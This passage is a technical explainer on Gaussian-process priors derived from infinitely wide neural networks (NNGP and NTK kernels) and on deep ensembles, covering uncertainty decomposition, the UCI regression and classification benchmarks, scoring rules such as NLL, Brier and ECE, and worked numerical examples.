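# Infinite-width Gaussian-process priors and deep ensembles: predictive uncertainty on small tabular datasets

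## What is being compared, on which data, and by which scores?

Infinite-width Gaussian processes and deep ensembles are two ways of estimating the uncertainty of neural network predictions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers, and training adjusts the weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. An ordinary network fitted to a table of house sales predicts one price for a new house, with no indication of how far off that price may be. This is a serious omission when the table has only a few hundred rows, because many quite different functions fit so few rows about equally well but predict different prices for the new house.

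The Gaussian-process method starts from a network with random weights, which is a random function. As the network's hidden layers (the ones between input and output) grow infinitely wide, this function becomes a Gaussian process, for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution. Deep ensembles train several networks in the ordinary way, each from a different random starting point. The error bar combines the disagreement among the trained networks with the noise that each one predicts.

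Both methods produce a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible targets at a new input. For a numerical target, this is usually a bell curve whose centre is the prediction and whose spread gives the error bar.

The spread has two causes. Two houses with identical entries in every column may still sell at different prices, because the columns leave things out. More rows of the same kind do not remove this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to fix the function, and it shrinks as rows accumulate near the new input. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a paper on a software library for this kind of work, draw the line in the same place. If $f$ stands for the unknown function and $y_*$ for the target at a new input, the total variance splits exactly:

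$$\mathrm{Var}[y_*] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_* \mid f]\big).$$

Predictive variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average noise variance, and an epistemic part, which is the variance among the functions that remain plausible given the data. Gaussian processes and deep ensembles both use this decomposition but compute the two parts differently.

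### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. The standard textbook, by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, defines it by a property of finite sets: choose any finite number of inputs, and the function's values there are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ then fix the whole distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data arrive. The running example in the book's chapter *Regression* is the squared exponential kernel,

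$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

under which nearby inputs have almost the same value and distant inputs are almost unrelated. The length-scale $\ell$ sets what counts as near. An infinitely wide network has a kernel of its own, which follows from its architecture and slots into the same formulas.

The model for the data adds independent Gaussian noise to the function: $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with $\varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and the new input $x_*$, and $\mathbf{y}$ for the observed targets. Before the targets are known, they and the new function value have one joint Gaussian distribution:

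$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{y}\\ f_*\end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{0},\ \begin{bmatrix}K+\sigma_n^2 I & \mathbf{k}_*\\ \mathbf{k}_*^\top & k(x_*,x_*)\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

Learning consists of conditioning this distribution on the targets that actually occurred. Conditioning a Gaussian gives another Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

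The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed targets. The variance of the underlying function at $x_*$, written $v(x_*)$, is its prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the training inputs are to $x_*$. The predictive variance for a new noisy observation is $v(x_*) + \sigma_n^2$, where $v(x_*)$ is the epistemic part and the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is the aleatoric part. In this basic model, $\sigma_n^2$ is the same at every input.

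For example, suppose $\ell = 1$, $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$, and the only training point is $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. At $x_* = 1$ the kernel value is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, so the mean is $0.61/1.1 \approx 0.55$ and the variance is $1 - 0.37/1.1 \approx 0.67$. At $x_* = 3$ the mean is about 0.01 and the variance is practically 1, close to their prior values, because the training point is too far away to have much effect.

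If the observation is 5 instead of 1, the mean at $x_* = 1$ rises to about 2.8, but the variance stays at 0.67. For fixed hyperparameters (the length-scale, the noise variance and any other constants in the kernel), the error bars depend on where the training inputs lie but not on the target values observed there, because $\mathbf{y}$ does not occur in the formula for $v$. If the function varies much more sharply in one region of the input space than the kernel allows for, the error bars in that region do not widen. The targets can affect the error bars only through the choice of hyperparameters, which applies to the whole dataset.

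Computing the exact solution requires inverting or factorising an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$, as Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) note for GPs derived from networks in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. Going from 506 rows to 11,934 multiplies the work by about 13,000. The method is therefore fast on small tables, where epistemic uncertainty also tends to be large. The exact solution also depends on the Gaussian noise model. With class labels, the posterior has no closed form, and users have to sample from it or treat the labels as numbers.

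### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), which are finite networks whose weights have prior and posterior distributions instead of single values. Exact BNN posteriors are intractable, and approximating them requires substantial changes to training, while a deep ensemble requires two small changes.

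The network gets a second output. Besides the mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ it returns a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$, which a smooth transformation keeps positive, so the predicted noise can differ from row to row. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the observed targets in place of the usual squared error:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma_\theta^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

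A larger predicted variance shrinks the error term of the loss but raises the logarithmic term, and for an error of a given size the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. This creates a risk on small datasets, because a network that passes exactly through its training points can lower the loss without limit by shrinking the variance towards zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set a minimum variance of about one millionth for numerical stability, and they mention overfitting of the mean and variance as an open issue.

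The other change is to train $M$ networks of the same architecture independently, each with its own random initial weights and random row order. The recommended default is $M = 5$. Each network trains on the whole training set. Bagging, an older practice, trains each model on a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct rows, and it made results worse in the experiments. Adversarial training, an optional extra that adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, brought no significant gain on the regression tables.

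The ensemble's predictive distribution is the plain average of its members' distributions. For classification this means averaging the predicted class probabilities. For regression the average of several bell curves is a lumpier curve, which the method replaces with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\big) - \mu_*^2.$$

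Suppose the three members of an ensemble predict a house price, in thousands of dollars, with means 20, 22 and 27 and variances 4, 9 and 5. The ensemble's mean is 23. The aleatoric part of its variance is the average of the three variances, 6. The epistemic part is the variance of the three means, which lie 3, 1 and 4 away from 23, so it is $(9+1+16)/3 \approx 8.7$. The total variance is about 14.7, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 and a 95% interval from roughly 15.5 to 30.5. If all three members had predicted 23 with their variances unchanged, the interval would have been 18.2 to 27.8.

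Both parts of this error bar depend on the observed targets, unlike the error bar of a GP with fixed hyperparameters. Because the ensemble has only five networks and the formula divides by $M$, the measured disagreement is on average four fifths of the variance across infinitely many such networks.

### The two testbeds

The regression benchmark goes back to *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015), in which Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested a new way of training BNNs on ten public tabular datasets. Researchers have used these datasets to compare such methods ever since, and call most of them "UCI" datasets after the data repository of the University of California, Irvine.

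| Table | Rows | Input columns | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 6 | 20 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 13 | 20 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 8 | 20 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 8 | 20 |
| Wine Quality Red | 1,599 | 11 | 20 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 20 |
| Power Plant | 9,568 | 4 | 20 |
| Naval Propulsion | 11,934 | 16 | 20 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 9 | 5 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 515,345 | 90 | 1 |

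Each split randomly assigns 90% of the rows to training and 10% to testing, and the reported score is the average over splits. Inputs and targets are rescaled to have mean zero and variance one on the training rows, and predictions are converted back to the original units before scoring. The networks are very small by present standards, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for Protein and Year), and train for 40 passes through the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same set-up for deep ensembles. Adlam and colleagues tested their infinite-width GPs on eight of the tables, leaving out Protein and Year, and set aside some of the training rows as a validation set for choosing hyperparameters.

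"Small" therefore covers a wide range of sizes. A Yacht split has 277 rows for training and only 31 for testing, so two or three unusual test rows can change its score, while a Naval split has nearly 1,200 test rows. The benchmark is still in use, and Lafage and colleagues include a loader for nine regression tables in their library.

The classification datasets usually come from *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014), which compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues started with the 165 classification datasets listed in the UCI repository in March 2013, dropped 57, including 25 that were too large and 27 in an awkward format, and added four of their own on fish fertility. Several of the resulting 112 had more than one column that could serve as the class, which brought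 the count to 121. The datasets have from 10 to 130,064 rows, 3 to 262 inputs, and 2 to 100 classes.

They encoded categories as integers, set missing entries to zero and standardised every input. To tune each classifier, they trained it with different settings on half the rows and chose the best settings using the other half. They then ran four-fold cross-validation on all the rows, testing on a different quarter each time, so the test folds include rows already used for tuning.

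Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, reduced the collection to suit kernel methods. They kept datasets of at most 5,000 rows and discarded those with a separate test file, where they had found an apparent bug in the preprocessing. Of the 90 datasets left, the median has 583 rows, 16 inputs and 3 classes, and a quarter have 178 rows or fewer.

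The two testbeds overlap a little. Both include the energy and red-wine tables, with wine quality treated as a number in the regression benchmark and as six classes in the classification collection. A bigger difference is in the scoring. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues measured accuracy and a version of it corrected for chance. Neither score depends on the probabilities behind a classifier's choice, so a high rank in that comparison is not evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

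### The scores

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and target. It is in the target's units and does not depend on the error bars.

As a test score, NLL is minus the log probability (for a numerical target, the log probability density) that the model assigned to the true target, averaged over the test rows. Lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each row contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + (y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that in expectation no stated distribution scores better than the true one. Its values are hard to interpret because they depend on the units of the target. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars lowers every NLL by $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. Negative values are therefore not unusual, and only differences between methods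 on the same table are meaningful. Hernández-Lobato and Adams report the same quantity with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

A model can have a better RMSE than another but a worse NLL. Suppose model A misses every target by 2 and predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, while model B misses every target by 3 and predicts a standard deviation of 3. A has the better RMSE (2 against 3), but its NLL is worse (8.2 against 2.5) because its errors are four times its predicted standard deviation.

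Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a common shortcut, which is to train five networks on squared error, without the variance output, and use only their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. On Boston Housing, the shortcut had an RMSE of 3.09 and the full deep ensemble 3.28, a gap well within the reported variation, but the shortcut's NLL was 17.28 and the full ensemble's was 2.41. On Power Plant, the RMSEs were 4.08 for the shortcut and 4.11 for the full ensemble, while the NLLs were 35.78 and 2.79.

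The shortcut leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, and where noise dominates, five networks can agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount. It did no harm on Naval, where the predictions are almost exact (−5.68 against −5.63). On Boston, one network with a variance output already scored 2.55, so most of the improvement came from learning the noise and only the last 0.14 from using five networks instead of one.

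Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For regression, one can check it by forming an 80% interval for every test row and counting how many targets fall inside. On Year Prediction MSD, the 80% intervals based only on disagreement among the ensemble's networks contained 20% of the targets. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, those standard deviations were about a fifth of the right size. For the ensemble with learned variances, the share of targets inside the intervals was close to the stated percentages.

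For classification, NLL is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With three classes and a forecast of 70%, 20% and 10%, the squared differences sum to 0.14 if the 70% class is correct and to 1.34 if the 10% class is. The Brier score is also proper, and unlike NLL it is bounded, which limits how much one confident error can change the average. Papers scale the score differently. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes, but Adlam and colleagues report a value above 1 on a ten-class problem, where the divided score cannot exceed 0.2.

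Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. For example, if one bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 90% and 48 are right, and another has 40 with a mean confidence of 60% and 24 are right, the gaps are 10 points and zero, and the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.06$.

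ECE is not a proper scoring rule. On a balanced two-class problem, a classifier that gives every row a 50% probability for each class has an ECE of zero because it is right half the time, even though it does not distinguish between the rows. ECE is also noisy on small tables. The median dataset has 583 rows, so a quarter held out for testing is 146 rows, or about 15 in each of ten bins. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured in a bin of 15 typically differs from that by about ten percentage points through chance.

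## How does a network architecture define a prior over functions?

Modelers choose the squared exponential kernel by hand, for its smoothness. A neural network's kernel instead comes from the distribution over its weights. Each random draw of the weights gives a different function, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over functions.

*Computing with infinite networks* (Williams, 1997) shows that Bayesian predictions depend on the weights only through this distribution over functions. Once we know the joint prior of the function's values at the training inputs and the new input, we can compute the prediction without the weights. Two architectures that induce the same prior over functions therefore make the same predictions from the same data, even if their weights look very different. This joint prior has no convenient formula for a finite network, but it is Gaussian in the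 limit of infinite width.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a bias of its own:

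$$z_j(x) = a_j + \sum_{k=1}^{d} U_{jk}x_k, \qquad f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,\phi(z_j(x)).$$

All the weights and biases are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, the input weights $\sigma_w^2/d$ and the output weights $\sigma_w^2/N$. The output is a sum of $N$ random terms, and without the division by $N$ it would have no limit as $N$ grows. The sum's standard deviation would be ten times as large with 5,000 units as with 50.

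At a given input, the terms $W_j\phi(z_j(x))$ are independent and identically distributed, since each hidden unit has its own weights from the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms with finite variance approaches a Gaussian. The outputs at several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ form a vector that is a sum of $N$ independent, identically distributed vectors, one for each hidden unit, so it becomes jointly Gaussian as $N$ grows. Since this is true of any finite set of inputs, the random function is by definition a GP in the limit. Radford Neal derived this result in 1994.

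The GP's mean is zero because the output weights have mean zero. In the covariance, all products of two different output weights average to zero, which leaves

$$K^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))\big].$$

Two inputs have strongly correlated function values if the same hidden units tend to take large values at both.

Neal's argument shows that a limiting GP exists but does not evaluate the expectation. Williams did so for two activation functions. One is the error function (erf), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that closely resembles the tanh function of many networks. Write $\tilde{x} = (1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input with a 1 in front, and $S$ for the covariance matrix of a hidden unit's bias and input weights. Then

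$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z(x))\phi(z(x'))\big] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2\,\tilde{x}^\top S\,\tilde{x}'}{\sqrt{(1+2\tilde{x}^\top S\tilde{x})(1+2\tilde{x}'^\top S\tilde{x}')}}.$$

Far from the origin, this kernel is close to $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. That expression is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Unlike the squared exponential, which depends only on the distance between the inputs, this kernel changes when both inputs move by the same amount, because weights centred on zero give the origin a special role. In a standardised table, the origin is the average row.

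Williams's other case is a network whose hidden units are Gaussian bumps with random centres. Its kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by factors that decay away from the origin. As the centres spread over an ever larger region, those factors flatten out, leaving only the squared exponential. The squared exponential, the standard GP kernel, is therefore a limiting case of a network kernel. However, Williams notes that the output weights would need unbounded variance in that limit, so the central limit theorem would no longer apply.

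### More layers

In a deeper network, the weighted sums in one layer pass through $\phi$ and become the inputs of the next. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extend the argument by induction and call the result the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). They let the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. When a layer's turn comes, its inputs are already independent draws from a GP, so its own sums again consist of independent, identically distributed terms. Each layer's kernel follows from the one before:

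$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},$$

$$K^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,K^{l-1})}\big[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))\big].$$

For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the prior is a GP with kernel $K^L$. Computing $K^l$ from $K^{l-1}$ requires an expectation over only two numbers, $z(x)$ and $z(x')$, which are jointly Gaussian with variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. Each step is therefore at most a two-dimensional integral. Where the integral has no closed form, Lee and colleagues tabulate it once on a grid and interpolate. On 50,000 images, computing the kernel took 90 to 140 seconds per layer on 64 processors, less than the 180 to 220 seconds for solving the GP's linear equations.

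In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) prove that a network whose hidden layers widen together, even at different rates, converges to the same GP as one whose layers widen one at a time. This needed proof because the inputs to the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian at any finite width, and the speed at which they approach the limit might have affected the layers above. The units of a deeper layer are not independent at finite width, since they share all the layers below, but they are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The researchers complete the proof with a version of the central limit theorem for exchangeable variables.

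An appendix by Lee and colleagues explains this more intuitively. If the hidden values of one layer are held fixed, the sums in the next layer are linear combinations of Gaussian weights, so they are exactly Gaussian at any width. Their covariance depends on the average of $\phi(z_j(x))\phi(z_j(x'))$ over the $N$ units. A finite network is thus a GP with a random kernel. Widening the layers makes the kernel less random, because the variance of that average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

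The result needs few assumptions about the network. Matthews and colleagues require a continuous activation function that grows at most linearly, $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$, which the ReLU and the usual S-shaped functions satisfy. This bound rules out functions whose output has infinite variance when the input is Gaussian. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) replaces the assumption of Gaussian weights with conditions on the moments of the weight distribution.

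Matthews and colleagues tested how quickly the prior converges by comparing the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks at ten inputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting GP. The distance between the two sets shrank as width increased at every depth they tried. At a given width, the distance was larger for deeper networks, so a deeper network has to be wider before the GP describes it well.

### The ReLU kernel worked by hand

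For the ReLU, the expectation has a closed form that Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived as part of a family they call arc-cosine kernels. Write $v$ and $v'$ for the previous layer's variances at $x$ and $x'$, and $\theta$ for the angle whose cosine is the previous layer's correlation between them. With the weight and bias variances included, the recursion becomes

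$$K^l(x,x') = \frac{\sigma_w^2\sqrt{v\,v'}}{2\pi}\,\big((\pi-\theta)\cos\theta + \sin\theta\big) + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{K^{l-1}(x,x')}{\sqrt{v\,v'}}.$$

Cho and Saul used these kernels in support vector machines, which classify without a Bayesian posterior. They derived the multilayer version by applying one layer's feature map to its own output. The resulting formula is correct, but Matthews and colleagues note that this step is invalid, because the map's output may have infinitely many dimensions and so cannot serve as its input.

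The inputs $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$ have length one and are orthogonal. With a weight variance of 2 and no biases, the base case gives each input a variance of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ and the pair a covariance of 0. In each hidden unit, $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are therefore independent standard normal variables.

The ReLU of a standard normal variable has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The two hidden values are independent, so their expected product is $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$, and multiplying by the weight variance of 2 gives a covariance of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. The expected square of one hidden value is $1/2$, because the ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so the variance at each input is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. One hidden layer has therefore raised the correlation from 0 to $1/\pi$ and left the variance unchanged. Each further layer raises the correlation, which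 approaches 1 in very deep networks.

Because of this correlation, a single observation $y = 1$ at $(1,0)$ with noise variance 0.1 gives a prediction at $(0,1)$ with mean $0.32/1.1 \approx 0.29$ and variance $1 - 0.10/1.1 \approx 0.91$. Under the base kernel $K^0$, which corresponds to a linear model, the observation would have no effect on the prediction at $(0,1)$.

The activation function also determines how the GP predicts away from the data. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its ReLU kernel values with all other inputs by $c$. The GP's mean and the standard deviation of the underlying function therefore grow in proportion to distance along any line out from the origin. Far from the data, a squared exponential GP returns to its prior mean, and its error bars level off at their prior width. The prior variance also levels off with erf units, whose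 values stay between −1 and 1. Far from the origin, function values at opposite inputs are nearly perfectly anticorrelated under the one-layer erf kernel, but they are uncorrelated under the one-layer ReLU kernel without biases because no hidden unit is positive at both inputs.

### The neural tangent kernel

The NNGP kernel describes a network before training. A second kernel describes how training changes it. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps reduces the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Each parameter $\theta_p$ (a weight or bias) then moves at the rate $-\sum_i \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}(f(x_i)-y_i)$. Adding up the effects of all these movements on the output at some input $x$ gives

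$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). An error on training row $i$ moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $\Theta(x,x_i)$.

In a finite network, the NTK depends on the current weights, so it is random at initialization and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as width grows, it converges to a deterministic kernel that stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the layers widen, but the combined effect of these changes on the output does not shrink. The proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues think the result holds without this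 assumption.

They also write each weight as a standard normal variable times a fixed factor of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and train the variable. The random functions are the same as before, but the gradients scale differently, and the scaling is needed for the limit. In the notation used above, the limiting kernel follows from

$$\Theta^0(x,x') = K^0(x,x'),$$

$$\Theta^l(x,x') = K^l(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,K^{l-1})}\big[\phi'(z(x))\,\phi'(z(x'))\big]\,\Theta^{l-1}(x,x'),$$

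where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. (Jacot and colleagues set the weight variance to 1.) For the ReLU the slope is 0 or 1, so the expectation is simply the probability that $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are both positive, $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$.

The term $K^l$ comes from training the last layer, and the other term from training the layers below it. If only the last layer is trained, the derivatives in the definition of $\Theta$ are the hidden values (and a constant for the bias), and the sum reduces to the NNGP kernel. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) adds that training the last layer to convergence from random starts yields exactly the NNGP posterior with no observation noise. When all layers are trained, the distribution of the trained networks depends on both kernels.

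For the two orthogonal inputs, $\Theta^0(x,x') = 0$, so the lower-layer term is zero and the NTK equals the NNGP kernel, $1/\pi$. For an input with itself, the NTK is $1 + 2 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = 2$. The correlation is therefore $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$, half the NNGP's. Either kernel can be used in the GP regression formulas, but only the NNGP kernel is the covariance of the randomly initialised network. The library *Neural Tangents* (2019) computes both from a description of the architecture, and Adlam and colleagues used it for their infinite-width GPs.

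### Choosing the settings

An infinitely wide network has no width to choose, and exact inference removes the learning rate and the number of training steps. What remains is a handful of settings. For the UCI regression tables, Adlam and colleagues considered these values:

| Setting | What it controls | Values considered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Shape of the functions, behaviour far from the data | ReLU, erf |
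| Hidden layers | Number of steps in the recursion | 1, 4, 16 |
| Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | Scale of the part that varies with the inputs | 1, 2, 4 |
| Bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ | Covariance shared by all inputs | 0, 0.09, 1 |
| Output-layer variances | Overall scale of the function | Same as other layers, or 1 (weights) and 0 (bias) |
| Noise $\sigma_n$ | Aleatoric part of the error bar | 20 values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ |

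These settings apply equally to every column. The recursion depends on the inputs only through $x\cdot x'$ and their lengths, so after standardisation an irrelevant column counts as much as a useful one. Williams's formula allows a separate weight variance for each column, but this adds many more settings.

One way to choose is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior and the noise model together gave to the training targets. With $A = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, its logarithm is

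$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12\log|A| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood is higher when the observed targets are typical of the prior. The complexity term is lower for flexible priors, which spread their probability over many possible datasets. Choosing a prior by maximizing the log marginal likelihood uses every training row and needs no validation set.

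This is also how the targets can influence a GP's error bars. Suppose a constant $c$ multiplies the whole matrix $A$. The marginal likelihood is highest at $c = \mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}/n$, so targets that are large relative to the prior's scale widen all the error bars by the same factor. In the earlier squared exponential example, the standard deviation at $x_* = 1$ was 0.82 after an observation of 5 at $x = 0$. Fitting $c$ gives $25/1.1 \approx 22.7$ and raises the standard deviation to 3.9. One observation is far too few for such a fit, but the mechanism is the same on a full table.

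Matthews and colleagues chose the weight, bias and noise variances this way for their three 100-row datasets, after finding that fixed values often suited larger datasets too poorly to give interesting results. Lee and colleagues point out that the kernel is differentiable with respect to its settings, which allows gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood, but they chose the settings with a validation set. For each depth and activation function, they tried 900 combinations of weight and bias variance. They did not tune the noise variance, which they set to $10^{-10}$ and raised only when the matrix computation failed. A model fitted like that has almost no aleatoric uncertainty, so it would be a poor choice for a noisy table.

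A validation set measures predictions directly, but on small tables it is unreliable for choosing a kernel and noise level. The values in the table above give 108 kernels, or 2,160 combinations with the noise levels. On Yacht, a tenth of the data is 31 rows, and with so many candidates, the combination that predicts those rows best probably does so partly by luck. The marginal likelihood doesn't need a validation set, but it relies more heavily on the model because it scores the targets under the assumed prior and Gaussian noise.

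Williams describes a third option: put a prior on the settings and average the predictions over their posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from distributions that have no closed form. The weights are already integrated out, so only a few dimensions are left to sample. But the GP limit requires the settings to stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. If the output weights share a random variance, the hidden units' contributions are no longer independent, and the central limit theorem no longer applies. The full model is then a mixture of GPs.

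### Class labels

A network for a problem with $C$ classes has $C$ outputs. In the infinite-width limit, these outputs are GPs with the same kernel. They are independent even though they share every hidden layer, because they are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian. There are two ways to turn these functions into class probabilities.

The more principled approach to classification passes the outputs through the softmax function, as ordinary classifiers do, so that class $i$ has probability $e^{f_i(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. The posterior is then proportional to a Gaussian prior times one softmax factor per training row, and it has no closed form. Adlam and colleagues sample from it using elliptical slice sampling. Each step draws a new set of function values from the prior, then searches the ellipse through the current and new values for a point with a high enough likelihood. The class probabilities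 are softmax values averaged over the samples. The sampler tracks one value per training row and class, which is about 1,750 values for a table with 583 rows and 3 classes, and far more for the image data Adlam and colleagues used.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their softmax GP had an accuracy of 51.8% and an ECE of 0.072. A finite network with the same shared settings had an accuracy of 48.7% and an ECE of 0.209, and tuning all the network's settings separately did not improve its ECE. Because the priors matched, this is evidence that training was partly responsible for the network's overconfidence. But the comparison is with a single network, and a deep ensemble would have been a harder test.

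The other way is to treat the labels as numbers. Lee and colleagues gave each image ten regression targets, 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the rest, and predicted the class with the highest posterior mean. Inference is exact and fast, but the result is a set of Gaussians over label values, most of which are impossible, and turning them into probabilities takes a heuristic. Adlam and colleagues compare three:

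- The probability that class $i$ has the largest value when one draws a value for every class from its Gaussian, estimated by simulation.
- The product over the other classes $j$ of $\Phi\big((\mu_i-\mu_j)/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}\big)$, rescaled so that the results sum to one. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.
- The softmax of the posterior means, which ignores the variances.

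Suppose the means for three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for each class, the pairwise product gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 1%. Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 changes these to 58%, 27% and 14%. The softmax gives 43%, 32% and 26% in both cases. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Adlam and colleagues found that the simulated and pairwise probabilities were well calibrated without adjustment, while the softmax needed a scaling factor fitted on a validation set.

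They suggest that the heuristics may work because most of the uncertainty in such data is epistemic, but in many tables it is not. For example, a table might have 100 training rows with practically the same inputs, 60 in class A and 40 in class B. The right probability for A is about 60%. GP regression on 0/1 labels, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.24, gives posterior means of about 0.6 and 0.4 and an epistemic standard deviation of only 0.05. The pairwise formula gives A a probability of 99.8%, or 61% if the noise variance is added to the epistemic variance. On a table with noisy labels, the calibration of this method can therefore depend almost entirely on how the noise is handled.

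## Is a deep ensemble of very wide networks a Bayesian posterior?

A deep ensemble of very wide networks is not, in general, a Bayesian posterior. A very wide network starts as a random draw from the NNGP prior, and gradient descent then changes it at a rate set by the NTK. The trained networks are draws from a GP whose variance depends on both the NNGP kernel and the NTK, whereas the variance of a GP posterior depends on only one kernel.

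### What training does to a random function

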